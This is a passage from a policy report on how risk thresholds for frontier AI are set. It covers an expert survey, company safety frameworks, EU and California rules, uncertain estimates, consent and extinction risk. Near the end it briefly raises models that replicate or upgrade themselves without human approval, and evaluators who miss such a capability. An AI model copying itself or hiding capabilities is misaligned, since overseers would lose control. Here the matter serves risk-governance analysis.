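| Base them on the risks people accept in common activities | −0.02 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
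| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Participants mildly supported using expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis to set thresholds, and the differences between these scores are too small to matter. They agreed that the public should have some input (0.66), and agreed more strongly that the people most affected by the risks should (1.04). The low score for the statement about common activities doesn't contradict this, because that statement referred to behaviour such as driving. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest in the survey.

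The survey measured agreement with statements and did not elicit an acceptable probability of any harm. Someone who strongly agreed that expert opinion should set the limit might have been thinking of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. The participants were experts themselves, which may have made them more favourable to expert opinion. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it did not ask directly whether they are appropriate.

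Participants strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). On average, they were neutral about whether unreliable estimates rule out a strict ban on release in such cases (0.00). Participants outside the private sector tended to agree with basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

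### What developers and the EU ask for

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. None stated an acceptable risk as a probability and severity together, and none explained how the company had decided what was acceptable.

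Some companies did specify a severity. xAI's framework referred to attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These definitions identify the outcomes the companies want to prevent, but they don't establish whether the companies would release a model with a 1% or a 0.001% chance of causing one.

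Capability thresholds can be vague in the same way. Jackson and colleagues list one from the AI company Magic. A model crosses it if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The time and budget are precise, but "a substantial chance" could mean 5% or 50%.

xAI has tied some of its thresholds to benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that these covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests and planned to add thresholds later. Outsiders can check a benchmark limit more easily than a word like "substantial", but the company still needs a risk model to connect a test score to a probability of harm.

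Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks let the companies take competitors into account. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer's model had similar capabilities without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own release would then add little risk. But if five companies each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk on these grounds, the total increase is about half a percentage point, and people who would accept 0.1 points from one release may not accept the total.

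The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more structure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies must apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin should allow for later improvements in the model, evaluations that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. Companies must also give their reasons for releasing a model. But they may express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in percentages or euros, so it seems possible to comply with the Code without stating an acceptable probability.

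California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. This could discourage companies from stating numerical limits, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a limit of 1 in 1,000 than that it accepted an "unacceptable" risk.

Companies often revise these frameworks and have already replaced some of the versions the two assessments covered. Both assessments were also too early to show whether any company cited a numerical level of acceptable risk when it released a model later in 2026. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the companies' usual way of judging risk.

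### Unreliable estimates

Koessler and colleagues say the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk is extremely hard to estimate. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

Capability thresholds have this problem too. Anyone who considers a model safe at 15% in the grid example has assumed something about the number of attacks, even if they haven't written it down.

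A company can also account for uncertainty when it applies the limit, which gives it a principled way to choose a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The middle estimate meets the limit, but expected value depends on the average, which is 0.37%. A company that considered only the middle estimate would therefore accept almost four times the risk its limit allows. With the same tenfold uncertainty in each direction, the middle estimate would have to be below about 0.027% for the average to meet the limit.

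The calculation doesn't help if analysts understate the range. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects risk limits from many industries, objects to rules that would lead AI companies to produce "fake low probabilities". It prioritizes abundant caution over perfectly calibrated estimates. But even a cautious company has to decide when it has reduced the risk enough.

### Conflicts of interest

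Participants in the OECD-Oxford survey worried about conflicts of interest more than almost anything else. They strongly agreed that such conflicts can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate steps of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the overall risk estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

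An elicited limit can be manipulated too. A company that wants a lenient limit could choose a rating method instead of a gamble, describe the benefits last, or fill the panel with people who approved its earlier releases. The best protection is probably to have an outside organisation run the interviews, with the method, questions and panel fixed beforehand. The organisation should also finish the interviews before anyone estimates the model's risk, because a company that already knows the risk is 3.5% has a reason to keep looking for a panel that will accept 4%.

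### People who did not agree to the risk

The hospital patients who might die in the attack gain little from a coding assistant, and the engineer can't consent on their behalf. Koessler and colleagues mention a separate test, under which a risk is acceptable if the people affected have consented to it, but a company that releases a model worldwide can't ask everyone.

Regulators in other industries can't either, but they have ways to protect people who would bear the risk. They cap the risk to each individual, and some hold public consultations. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

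A cap on individual risk would lower the engineer's limit. If the region has 3 million residents, a 4% chance of 300 deaths gives them an average risk of 4 in a million, four times the common annual limit of 1 in a million. Meeting that limit would reduce the acceptable chance of the attack from 4% to 1%. But if all the deaths would be among 30,000 hospital patients, the regional average understates the patients' risk, and keeping their average risk within the limit would reduce the acceptable chance to 0.01%.

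Defenders of a release could reply that withholding a model also affects people who were never asked. This reply is strong for a model that would help discover drugs, since sick people might die without them, but much weaker for a coding assistant. It also assumes that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one, which many people would reject.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate source of such limits and say they also have better incentives than companies. A regulator that surveyed the public and the people most at risk would have a better claim to speak for them than a company with a panel of engineers. Its authority would still be incomplete, because a model released in one country can cause deaths in another whose citizens have no say over the regulator.

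### Harms that may be too large to gamble on

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. The common individual limit would therefore cap the risk of extinction at 1 in a million a year. Extending the Dutch formula to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 6 × 10²² a year. Neither rule was written for extinction, and no current evaluation could show that a model meets even the more lenient one. Aaronson's possible limit of 2%, if it covered a single year, would be 20,000 times higher than 1 in a million.

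*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that the risk people accept of a skyscraper collapsing is much too high when everyone's lives are at stake and there are no second chances. US structural standards are already stricter when more depends on a building. For the least severe type of failure, the target annual probability is about 1 in 8,000 for storage sheds and 1 in 200,000 for hospitals.

The post's argument relies partly on its claim that humanity faces no looming existential threat that only superintelligence could prevent. If there were such a threat, refusing to build superintelligence would also risk extinction. The risk of a pandemic or nuclear war, however high, justifies accepting risk from AI only to the extent that AI would reduce it.

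One way to avoid asking for tiny probabilities is to set red lines, which Schuett and colleagues define as capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Scientists at an international meeting in 2024 proposed several, including a ban on systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist. Survey participants agreed that there should be red lines (1.01) and that companies should pause development and deployment if a model crosses one (1.27).

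Even with a red line, a company must decide how much risk to accept, because evaluators can miss a capability. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being able to copy itself, and the test misses this ability one time in 100 but never gives a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 0.25% chance of having crossed the red line, and a company that releases it has decided that this chance is low enough.
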